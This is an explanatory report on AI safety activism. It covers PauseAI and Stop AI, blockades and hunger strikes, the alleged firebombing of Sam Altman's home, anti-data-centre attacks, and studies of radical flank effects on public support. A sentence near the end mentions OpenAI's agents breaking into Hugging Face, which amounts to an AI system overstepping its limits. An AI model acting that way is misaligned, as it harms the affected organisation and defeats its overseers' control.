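Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of that March inspired its name. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and that the Future of Life Institute is now its largest funder. PauseAI's protests have since grown, but it still holds only lawful ones. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, runs PauseAI US. She had just landed on her way to a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when she heard about the attack on Altman's home.

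Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI at first, but they wanted to commit civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men launched Stop AI in 2024. Reichstadter already had a long record of this kind of protest. In 2022, he had chained himself to a security fence and climbed to the top of a bridge in Washington to oppose the Supreme Court's decision on abortion.

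PauseAI forbids its volunteers to break the law, while Stop AI accepts lawbreaking as long as it's nonviolent. The groups have disagreed about this from the start, though they are easy to confuse because their names are similar and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI.

### Blocking OpenAI's doors

Members of Stop AI began blocking the entrances to OpenAI's San Francisco offices in late 2024, and police arrested several of them over the following months. A judge ordered Reichstadter to stay away from the company's premises, and in early December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly violating that order.

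Members facing trial wanted to argue that they had acted out of necessity. In California, a defendant who uses this defence has to show that:

- they acted in an emergency, to prevent significant harm;
- they had no adequate legal alternative;
- they didn't create a greater danger than the one they were trying to avert;
- they believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too;
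- they hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency themselves.

Blocking a door creates very little danger, so the third condition is easy to meet. The first is more plausible than it sounds, since the heads of several AI companies have themselves warned of extinction, but a prosecutor would ask why there was an emergency on that particular morning. The second looks like the hardest, because PauseAI was lobbying legally against the same danger in the same period. A defendant could answer that the lobbying wasn't working. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected much the same answer from people who had disrupted a tax office to protest against American policy in El Salvador, reasoning that Congress could always change the policy. The ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, and OpenAI's conduct isn't government policy, but the reasoning would still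 be a problem for Stop AI.

Protesters can benefit from the defence even if they lose, because a trial lets them put their case to a jury and perhaps question an executive under oath. In November 2025 a member of Stop AI's defence team served Altman with a subpoena, an order to give evidence, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The incident made national headlines.

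### Hunger strikes and the arrests at Anthropic

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Two other activists, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that his company would halt frontier development if all other major developers agreed to do the same. Nine months later Anthropic said of its own accord that it would expect to slow down or pause under similar conditions.

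A larger protest, of more than 100 people, took place outside the headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Many came to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. KQED reports that the protesters included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave a speech. Some people came because they were worried about a financial bubble in AI shares rather than about extinction.

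Most of the crowd had left by the time police arrested the four people blocking the doors. Pho then saw officers line up in front of the entrance while Stop AI members kept walking around the building with signs. Reichstadter, one of the four, co-founded Stop AI, but the group had announced in April that it had removed him in 2025, so his arrest is weak evidence about what its current leaders had planned.

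Police in New York also arrested at least four people that day, at a protest with very different aims outside the Nasdaq's building in Times Square. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the group behind it, Stop Funding Billionaires, objected that index funds would put working people's pensions into Anthropic's shares while early investors cashed out. Protesters also condemned Anthropic's part in surveillance and war. Attributing both sets of arrests to fear of extinction would double the number.

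Elliot Callender began his hunger strike outside Anthropic four days later. His main demand was that the company "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement) (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). His other conditions ranged from mild to ruinous. They included that Anthropic stop training and developing AI, that it put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, and, as TechSpot reports, that it warn that AI might kill everyone. Meeting any one condition would be enough to end the strike. Anthropic had already warned investors of "existential risks", so a public warning might not do it much harm.

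Several people joined him in skipping Thanksgiving dinner. On the eighth day he held a sign that called recursive self-improvement a "really stupid idea", which has the same initials. He was still on strike on 2 December, when Pho described a gap between how urgent the danger seems to AI safety advocates and how open they are to drastic measures.

### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

The first serious threat came from Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI. In November 2025 he allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, during an internal dispute. Kirchner had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and told the police it feared he might harm AI company employees.

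Goldman reports that on 21 November callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco and "murder people". OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. No attack followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing when Goldman wrote about him the following April.

The serious accusations against Kirchner come from his former colleagues and from callers to the police, and he hasn't publicly given his own account. It's also unclear how much his fear of AI contributed to the alleged assault, which Stop AI says began as an argument over access to the group's money.

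### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

In Villalobos (2026), *Criminal Complaint*, an FBI special agent gives a sworn account of the April attack. The complaint accuses Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a lit petrol bomb at Altman's property at about 3:37 a.m., setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found more incendiary devices in his possession.

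They also found a document in three parts, a version of which he seems to have emailed to people at his former college that day:

- The first part, "Your Last Warning", had his name on it. In it he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill" he had to lead by example. He listed the names and addresses of other AI executives, board members and investors.
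- In the second part he discussed the danger of AI under a title that mentioned "our impending extinction".
- The third part was a letter to Altman. If Altman survived, he was to take it as a divine sign that he should redeem himself.

If the document is genuine, Moreno-Gama's stated motive was fear that AI would end humanity, and he wanted other people to copy him. He had been writing about extinction on Substack, a blogging site, since January, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026).

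Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was mentally ill, though illness and ideology could both have played a part. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), his public defender, Diamond Ward, calls the case "a property crime at best", since nobody was injured. At a bail hearing, Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but kept him in custody as a danger to the public. Courthouse News reports that the judge cited the "lengthy" time Moreno-Gama had spent preparing. That preparation makes a sudden impulse unlikely but doesn't rule out psychosis, since people can plan carefully while acting on a delusion.

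California has charged him with crimes including attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm, so the firearm charge doesn't mean he had a gun.

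Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). On 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial. His lawyers weren't asking for diversion at that point and said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

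### His links to PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama had only a slight connection to PauseAI, though some commentators called him a PauseAI activist. PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he joined its public server on Discord, a chat service, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there, roughly one every three weeks. It says he attended no events, joined no campaigns and had no role. PauseAI has an obvious interest in playing down the link, but the police and the FBI haven't contradicted its account.

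In a message from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". This sounds ominous in hindsight, but at the time a reader could easily have taken it as a call to join a march. Plenty of campaigners write similar messages.

His contact with Stop AI was even briefer. He joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped using the forum. Stop AI says this was several months before the attack.

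### The gunfire two days later

Many outlets reported a second attack on Altman's home that weekend. At about 1:40 a.m. on Sunday 12 April, someone in a car apparently fired a gun near the property. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man and seized three firearms.

Reports differed on whether the shooting targeted Sam Altman's home. Shapiro's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) cites police as saying that shots hit the house, but adds that it was unclear whether the two suspects had meant to target it. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026), was less careful, although the article notes that the police press release mentioned neither Altman nor a motive. According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson said the incident was unrelated to Altman and that nothing indicated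 his home had been a target.

The booking charge supports OpenAI's version. Police booked both suspects for negligent discharge of a firearm, which covers firing a gun recklessly without aiming at anyone, and not for California's more serious offence of shooting at an inhabited house. The charge doesn't settle the question, because police may have lacked evidence for the more serious offence so soon after the arrests. But nobody has produced any sign that the suspects cared about AI, and OpenAI had little reason to play down an attack on its own chief executive. The incident shouldn't count as anti-AI violence unless better evidence turns up.

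### How the groups enforced nonviolence

PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the firebombing. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). The groups' earlier conduct is better evidence of how seriously they take nonviolence, because almost any group would condemn a firebombing the day after it happened.

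PauseAI forbids violence, intimidation and harassment. Elmore says it vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that people with extreme views don't speak for it. It can't vet everyone who joins its public chat server, so it relies on moderators there. They had flagged one of Moreno-Gama's 34 messages as ambiguous and warned him, though PauseAI says none of the messages explicitly called for violence. They banned him after the attack. A moderator also began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, until others realised that investigators might need them. To its credit, PauseAI disclosed the deletions itself, though they could have looked like destruction of evidence.

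Kirchner's case was much harder for Stop AI because he was a founder. The group expelled him and went to the police, which was about as firm a response as a small protest group could manage. Five people now share the leadership. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that the attack on Altman's home made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". A month earlier the group had taken part in a San Francisco march called Stop the AI Race.

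Rules like these work well on people who want to stay in the group, but much less well on strangers. Moreno-Gama obeyed Stop AI's rule by going quiet, which left the moderators with nothing more to act on. In hindsight, they could perhaps have asked him why he wanted to know, but volunteer moderators can't be expected to assess every odd question as a psychiatrist would. Critics such as the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt blame the groups' warnings of extinction more than their moderation.

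### Attacks over data centres

Data centres have a much wider range of opponents. People who live near one may worry about noise, water or their electricity bills without any view on superintelligence. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by September 2026, police in the United States had arrested scores of people who protested against data centres or defied officials at local meetings.

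Local opposition to data centres has also turned violent. In April 2026, a few days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. The grievance appears to have been about what the city would let developers build, and nothing in the note suggested a fear of extinction.

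In July, climate activists from Extinction Rebellion threw balloons full of an acidic liquid at a Microsoft data centre under construction in Amsterdam. The group claimed responsibility and said the liquid would damage concrete and make steel rust faster, though nobody outside the group seems to know whether it did. Wilkins (2026), in *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid*, reports that the activists objected to the huge amount of electricity the centre would use in an area that already has shortages, and to the "anti-democratic power" of a few very rich people. They also said the project used a loophole in rules against very large data centres. The action resembles civil disobedience because the activists were open about it and attacked a building site rather than people, but trying to weaken a structure goes well beyond blocking an entrance.

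In September, vandals attacked Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Police think about ten people smashed its windows and covered its walls with graffiti, including the slogan "burn the data centers". The vandals also damaged an AI company's building nearby. Officers questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions, and no organisation has been named. The police described only damage to windows and walls, although the word "ransack" in Wilkins's headline suggests that the vandals also went through the offices.

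Wilkins links the vandalism to anxiety about an AI doomsday, but the slogan doesn't mention one. Mila would also be an odd target for someone with that fear, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause human extinction. The vandals may not have known this or cared. General hostility to AI or to the technology industry would explain the graffiti just as well.

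Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned Goldman against lumping together people who want to destroy technology and people who want to regulate or pause it. The distinction is useful here, but Moreno-Gama shared the second group's fears and allegedly used the first group's methods, so the table lists motives and organisations in separate columns.

| Date | Act | Target | Stated or apparent motive | Link to an organisation |
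|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lawful protest | Microsoft's lobbying office, Brussels | Danger from frontier AI | PauseAI |
| From late 2024 | Blocking doors | OpenAI, San Francisco | Fear of extinction | Stop AI |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes | Anthropic, San Francisco; Google DeepMind, London | Fear of extinction | Reichstadter co-founded Stop AI |
| November 2025 | Alleged assault, then alleged threats to kill | A colleague; OpenAI's staff | Unclear; a dispute within Stop AI came first | Kirchner co-founded Stop AI, which expelled him |
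| April 2026 | Shots at a home | An Indianapolis councillor | Local opposition to data centres | None known |
| 10 April 2026 | Alleged firebombing, then a threat to burn offices | Altman's home; OpenAI's headquarters | Fear of extinction | Moreno-Gama used public forums of PauseAI and Stop AI but had no role in either |
| 12 April 2026 | Gunfire | Unconfirmed; near Altman's home | None known | None known |
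| July 2026 | Throwing acid-filled balloons | Microsoft building site, Amsterdam | Climate, power shortages and the influence of the very rich | Extinction Rebellion |
| September 2026 | Smashing windows and spraying graffiti | Mila and a nearby AI company, Montreal | Hostility to data centres; otherwise unclear | None known |
| 19 November 2026 | Blocking doors; four arrests | Anthropic, San Francisco | Fear of extinction and of self-improving AI | Stop AI took part; Reichstadter was among the four |
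| 19 November 2026 | Blocking doors; at least four arrests | Nasdaq, New York | Pension savings, surveillance and war | Stop Funding Billionaires |
| From 23 November 2026 | Hunger strike | Anthropic, San Francisco | Fear of extinction and of self-improving AI | None known |

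## What do studies of other movements show about radical wings?

Disruptive protest usually makes the group behind it less popular. It can also make moderate groups in the same movement slightly more popular, at least when protesters block roads or damage property without hurting anyone. Studies of riots and armed groups are much less encouraging for moderates. Most of this research is about civil rights, climate change, animal farming or campaigns to overthrow governments, and there seems to be no published experiment on AI activism. People who argue about AI protest therefore use evidence from other causes. For example, one participant in *Don't associate AI safety with activism* quoted a psychology paper on extreme protest.

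### Contrast and association

The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's radical wing on support for its moderates. It can be positive or negative because two mechanisms, contrast and association, have opposite effects. Through contrast, someone who has just read about activists throwing stones may find a group with a petition more reasonable. Through association, the reader may instead decide that the whole movement is dangerous. Both can happen at once, so a study normally measures only their net effect.

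The sociologist Herbert Haines made the idea well known in the 1980s, although Jo Freeman had already used it in 1975 to describe parts of the American women's movement. Haines studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations in the 1950s and 1960s, as Waging Nonviolence (2022) recounts. White donors gave more money to the moderate organisations when militant Black Power groups appeared and riots broke out in the cities, contrary to the common belief that these donors withdrew their support.

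Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* classifies a group as radical or moderate by how legitimate its aims, rhetoric and tactics seem to outsiders. A group can therefore become moderate without changing. Martin Luther King's organisation looked radical next to the older and more cautious NAACP, but a few years later it looked moderate next to Black Power.

Donation records can't show what caused the donations. A radical group may turn to drastic tactics because a moderate rival is getting all the attention and money. Radical protests and donations to the moderate group would then rise together even if the protests had not increased the donations.

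### Experiments on moderates' popularity

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who reads about radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant first read about a group that had either a moderate or a radical agenda and used either moderate or radical tactics. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group in the same movement and rated it.

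The first experiment, with 1,116 participants, was about animal rights. When the first group's agenda was radical, it wanted people to stop eating animals altogether. When its tactics were radical, its activists blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, was about climate change. The radical agenda was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

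| Rating of the second, moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| How radical its tactics seemed, climate (100-point scale) | 19.1 | 14.9 |

In both experiments, the contrast with radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, but the effect was small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. There was about a 54% chance that a randomly chosen participant who had read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more than a randomly chosen participant who had not, where 50% would mean no effect. Republicans and Democrats reacted in much the same way.

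In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop four times as large as the moderates' gain. A radical agenda lowered support for that group even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, and made no detectable difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people learn more from what activists do than from a mission statement.

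In both experiments, the moderates also gained more from radical tactics when the radicals' agenda was moderate. In the animal rights experiment, they gained 0.42 points when the radicals' agenda was moderate and only 0.05 when it was radical. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it's worth testing because real groups that use radical tactics often have radical agendas too.

The design probably favours contrast. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. Simpson and colleagues say that association might outweigh contrast if more time passed in between or if opponents linked the groups.

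Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found less consistent effects in *The Radical Flank*. They showed 485 people fake newspaper articles about a British campaign for sustainable university catering, and 455 people fake articles about an American campaign against fracking. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first study, but in the second its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, also concluded that radical groups can either strengthen or weaken moderates.

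### A week on the M25

In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Ostarek and colleagues knew about the campaign beforehand, so they surveyed the same people before and after it. They published their study in 2024, but the figures here come from an earlier version by Social Change Lab, which researches protest. Of the 1,741 people who answered the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second.

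The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The COP27 climate summit was in the news at the same time and could also have raised support. However, support rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth on a seven-point scale, and with 0.14 points more identification with it.

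These numbers are very small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which at that rate would add about 0.02 points of support. Average support rose by 0.06 points, so the radical flank effect would explain about a third of the increase, and the summit or something else would explain the rest. Even that third is uncertain, because people who started following environmental news that fortnight might have heard more about both groups, and asking about the groups together could have encouraged respondents to contrast them.

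Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil wasn't associated with more support for climate policies. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, though well within the range of chance. There were also signs of polarisation, as greater awareness was associated with more support among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth and less among people who didn't. Simpson worked on this study too, so it isn't a fully independent confirmation of the experiments.

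### Does disruption damage the cause?

Protesters can lose support without reducing support for their goals. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) measured both kinds of support in six experiments, with 3,399 participants according to Psyciencia. They counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. Their examples included blocking highways and vandalising property, by movements as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion.

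In all six of the 2020 experiments, participants supported a movement less when its protesters used extreme actions. They saw the actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement and so identified with it less. In five of the six, support for the cause fell as well. Two of the same researchers also found the positive flank effect in 2022. The results are compatible because the 2020 experiments measured support for the movement whose protesters had used extreme actions, whereas the 2022 ones gave people a separate, moderate group to prefer.

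Other researchers disagree about the effect on a movement's cause. The psychologist Colin Davis, whose article appears in The Week's *Just Stop Oil*, lowered support for nonviolent protesters in experiments with British, American and Polish participants but found no effect on support for their demands. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in the UK. Participants thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property, but not of the wider climate movement or climate action. A sample of 178 could easily miss a small effect. Still, Simpson and colleagues also found no damage to the broader cause in their much larger samples, so any harm nonviolent disruption does to the cause is probably much smaller than the harm to the protesters' reputation.

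*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) looked at press coverage and polls over the group's whole three-year campaign, whereas experiments last minutes. Worry about climate change stayed high throughout, although only 16% of the public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil in 2023. Two of the three researchers have belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience.

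In a small survey that July, 83% of 250 people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say fairly accurately that it wanted to stop new oil and gas projects. Yet the number of newspaper articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of the protests. Public opinion moved towards new licences that summer and later moved back. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift to the government's arguments about energy security, because those who changed their minds were mainly Conservative voters and most people didn't know what the group wanted.

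The clearest harm was that the government cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher laws against protest, which apply to other groups too. Only 29% of the public favoured prison for disruptive nonviolent protest in general, but a majority approved of the prison sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists.

### Riots and the 1968 election

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow studied how Black-led protests affected American presidential elections between 1964 and 1972. He compared counties within 100 miles of a protest with similar counties further away. Nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, while violent ones lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. He counted a protest as violent if it involved at least 30 people and caused noticeable injuries or property damage.

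Places that had riots might have been turning Republican anyway, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the riots' effect. After King's murder on 4 April 1968, there were 137 violent protests in American cities, nearly all within a week. Rain keeps people at home, and it's hard to see why rain in one week of April would otherwise affect a vote in November. Wasow estimated that violent protests lowered the Democratic vote by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in counties that were at least 90% white. Rain earlier or later that month made no detectable difference, which supports the assumption that rain affected the vote only through the protests.

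Simpler comparisons give a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. These lower figures are probably safer, because rain falls on whole regions at once and the dry counties may have had other things in common. Even a loss close to that size would have mattered. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the riots, assuming they had caused a loss of about two points, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

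Newspapers seem to have played an important part in how protests affected voters. They covered peaceful protests, especially ones that police attacked, mainly in terms of civil rights, and violent protests mainly in terms of riots and disorder. But violence doesn't always push voters to the right. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that a riot in Los Angeles increased support for some education measures on the ballot. Enos, whom Blei quotes, also warns that racial politics have changed since the 1960s and that the riots of that decade were far more destructive than recent ones.

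### Armed groups and peaceful campaigns

People who advise movements to stay peaceful often cite a 2008 study by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, in which nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones about 26%. But movements often take up arms because peaceful methods look hopeless, so some of the violent campaigns might have failed even if they had stayed peaceful. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen since the 1990s, and researchers still debate why.

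Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, examined 106 nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. Of the 48 campaigns with an armed group fighting for a similar goal alongside them, 22 succeeded (46%), compared with 35 of the 58 without one (60%). With so few campaigns, a gap of this size could be due to chance. When the armed group came from within the campaign itself, 12 of 29 succeeded (41%), but the evidence that these campaigns do worse is only slightly stronger.

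The evidence on participation is stronger. Campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak and the others about 100,000, after allowing for the country's population. The regression behind these figures implies an even larger gap. Bigger campaigns were more likely to succeed, so armed groups may do harm by discouraging people from taking part. Low participation could also lead activists to take up arms. Chenoweth and Schock concluded that peaceful campaigns often succeed despite violent flanks "but seldom because of them".

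Another study from the same year, *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015), linked radical flanks to more severe state repression and to lower participation afterwards. Chenoweth judged in a later review of the field, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (2023), that organised armed violence appears to reduce a movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed violence such as rioting are more ambiguous.

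### Why the results differ

Haines and Wasow studied some of the same riots and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both could be right, because Haines counted donations, which came from a fairly small number of sympathetic people, while Wasow counted votes, including those of people who had never liked the movement much. A moderate organisation can raise more money than ever in the same year that the country elects a president who opposes its aims. Radicals will therefore tend to look more useful in studies that measure only donations or approval ratings than in studies of elections and policy.

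Timing also matters, because the contrast between moderates and radicals is strongest when the comparison is fresh. Someone who encounters the moderates months later may remember only that the movement was linked to violence. The experiments measured opinion immediately and the M25 survey did so within two weeks, but the voters in Wasow's study voted seven months after the riots of April 1968.

The positive findings also come mostly from protests that inconvenienced people or damaged property. Results are worse when protests do more serious harm. Deana Rohlinger, whose research Chenoweth and Schock summarise, found that moderate organisations in the American anti-abortion movement could benefit from the more extreme rhetoric of others, but had to distance themselves from them once they used violence.

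Distancing works only if the public can tell the groups apart. Participants in the experiments read a separate description of each group's name and methods. Newspaper readers seldom get such clear descriptions, and a movement's opponents have good reason to blur the difference.

### A drastic but lawful demand

The Sanders and Casar bill and MIRI's treaty are both drastic but lawful demands. The closest evidence comes from the results for a radical agenda in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. They suggest that a drastic demand will put many people off the group that makes it but leave support for more moderate groups roughly unchanged. If so, a proposal to ban superintelligence would have little effect on support for groups that want an audit law.

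The experiments didn't test whether radical demands shift the Overton window, though. They measured how people rated a group after ten minutes of reading, which can't show whether talk of a ban would make politicians more willing to consider licensing over several years. Freeman thought radical women's groups had strengthened the bargaining position of mainstream ones. This is some evidence for such an effect, but it comes from a single movement with no comparison.

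AI is also less familiar than climate change. Nearly everyone can tell that ending fossil fuels within a year is drastic, but many people don't know whether licensing AI models is mild or severe. They may judge later proposals against the first one they hear about. A drastic demand could therefore have a larger effect than it did in the experiments, but that effect could go in either direction.

A demand that includes airstrikes is harder to classify, because making it is lawful but carrying it out would involve violence. Simpson and colleagues counted advocating violence as a radical tactic, not a radical agenda, so the reassuring result about demands may not apply to this one.

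### Blocking a door

Judging by these studies, when Stop AI blocks a company's entrance, it will lose popularity, a moderate group might gain a little, and opinion about AI policy will hardly change. The loss of popularity is the safest prediction. The moderate group's gain depends on people knowing a moderate group they could support instead. About half the British public already supported Friends of the Earth before the M25 protests, and no AI safety group is anywhere near as well known. The most obvious candidate, PauseAI, also has a similar name to Stop AI. Social Change Lab thought the positive effect might work best in large movements, where the difference between radicals and moderates is clearer.

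The protests also get much less news coverage than Just Stop Oil did. By the end of the M25 campaign, 92% of survey respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and a protest can't affect the opinions of people who never hear about it. On the other hand, blocking an office mostly annoys the people who work there. Social Change Lab found no drop in support for climate policy after an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign against oil depots, and suspected this was because that campaign caused the public less trouble.

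A small movement may care less about average opinion. Davis points out that high-publicity protest may be a good way to find recruits, since so few people become activists. If a blockade slightly annoys a million people and brings in 200 committed volunteers, a group with a few hundred members might consider that worthwhile, while a group trying to win a vote in Congress might not.

### Attacking a person

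None of these experiments tested how people react to an attempt to kill somebody. The worst acts in the two experiments by Simpson and colleagues were throwing things at cars and advocating violence, so their positive result shouldn't be applied to a petrol bomb at someone's home. The riots Wasow studied and the armed groups Chenoweth and Schock studied did harm closer to that of such an attack, and neither study gives moderates reason to expect a benefit. The most likely effects are a loss of sympathy and fewer people willing to join a march. The second would be especially harmful to such a small movement.

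It is much harder to say how large the damage would be. Wasow measured the combined effect of 137 riots, and dividing his figures by that number wouldn't give the effect of one attack. Chenoweth and Schock studied campaigns against governments that were often willing to shoot protesters, so people deciding whether to stay home had to consider their survival in a way that someone considering a rally in London or San Francisco doesn't.

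Simpson and colleagues define a radical flank as a distinct group within a movement, with its own agenda or tactics. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had no role in any group, so he doesn't fit that definition. For the attack to make moderate organisations look more reasonable by contrast, people would have to compare him with organisations that most of them had never heard of. People could much more easily associate him with those organisations, because they regularly talk about the same fear of extinction that he stated.

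## Have threats and violence cost AI safety advocates credibility?

Opponents of AI safety advocates have cited the violence to discredit them, but nobody seems to have measured whether this worked. Research on other movements suggests that the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026 somewhat harmed advocates' reputation. The polls, laws and police reports since then can't confirm this, mostly because they measure something else or reflect views that people already held.

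A loss of credibility would look different in each audience, and each has a lookalike with another cause:

| Audience | Sign of lost credibility | Easy to mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Fewer people trust AI safety groups | Fewer people worry about AI |
| Lawmakers | Legislators cite the attack when they drop a bill or refuse a meeting | Opposition that began before the attack |
| Companies | Staff stop talking to advocates or giving researchers access | More guards at the door |
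| Funders | Donors cut grants and give the attack as a reason | Donors who never liked paying for advocacy |
| Police | Officers treat lawful AI safety groups as suspects | Surveillance of people who oppose data centres |

### The public

Americans were worried about AI both before and after the attack. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* cites a survey from early 2026 in which most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

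The pollsters asked different questions, so their results can't show whether concern rose or fell by a few points, but they do make a collapse unlikely. Even a precise comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the firebombing, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and four chief executives endorsed a slower pace in September. Those events may have raised concern by more than the firebombing lowered it.

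Concern about AI is also different from trust in the people who campaign against it. Someone can fear superintelligence and still think PauseAI is full of cranks. Opposition to data centres is even weaker evidence of trust in campaigners. PJ Media's *Law Enforcement Is Warning of 'Anti-Tech Extremism'* (2026) cites a Gallup poll, published in May, in which about seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, but many of them may have been worried about their electricity bills.

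The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public worries less about extinction from AI than about job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. This is compatible with the Quinnipiac result, since a person can be somewhat concerned about extinction and much more concerned about keeping a job.

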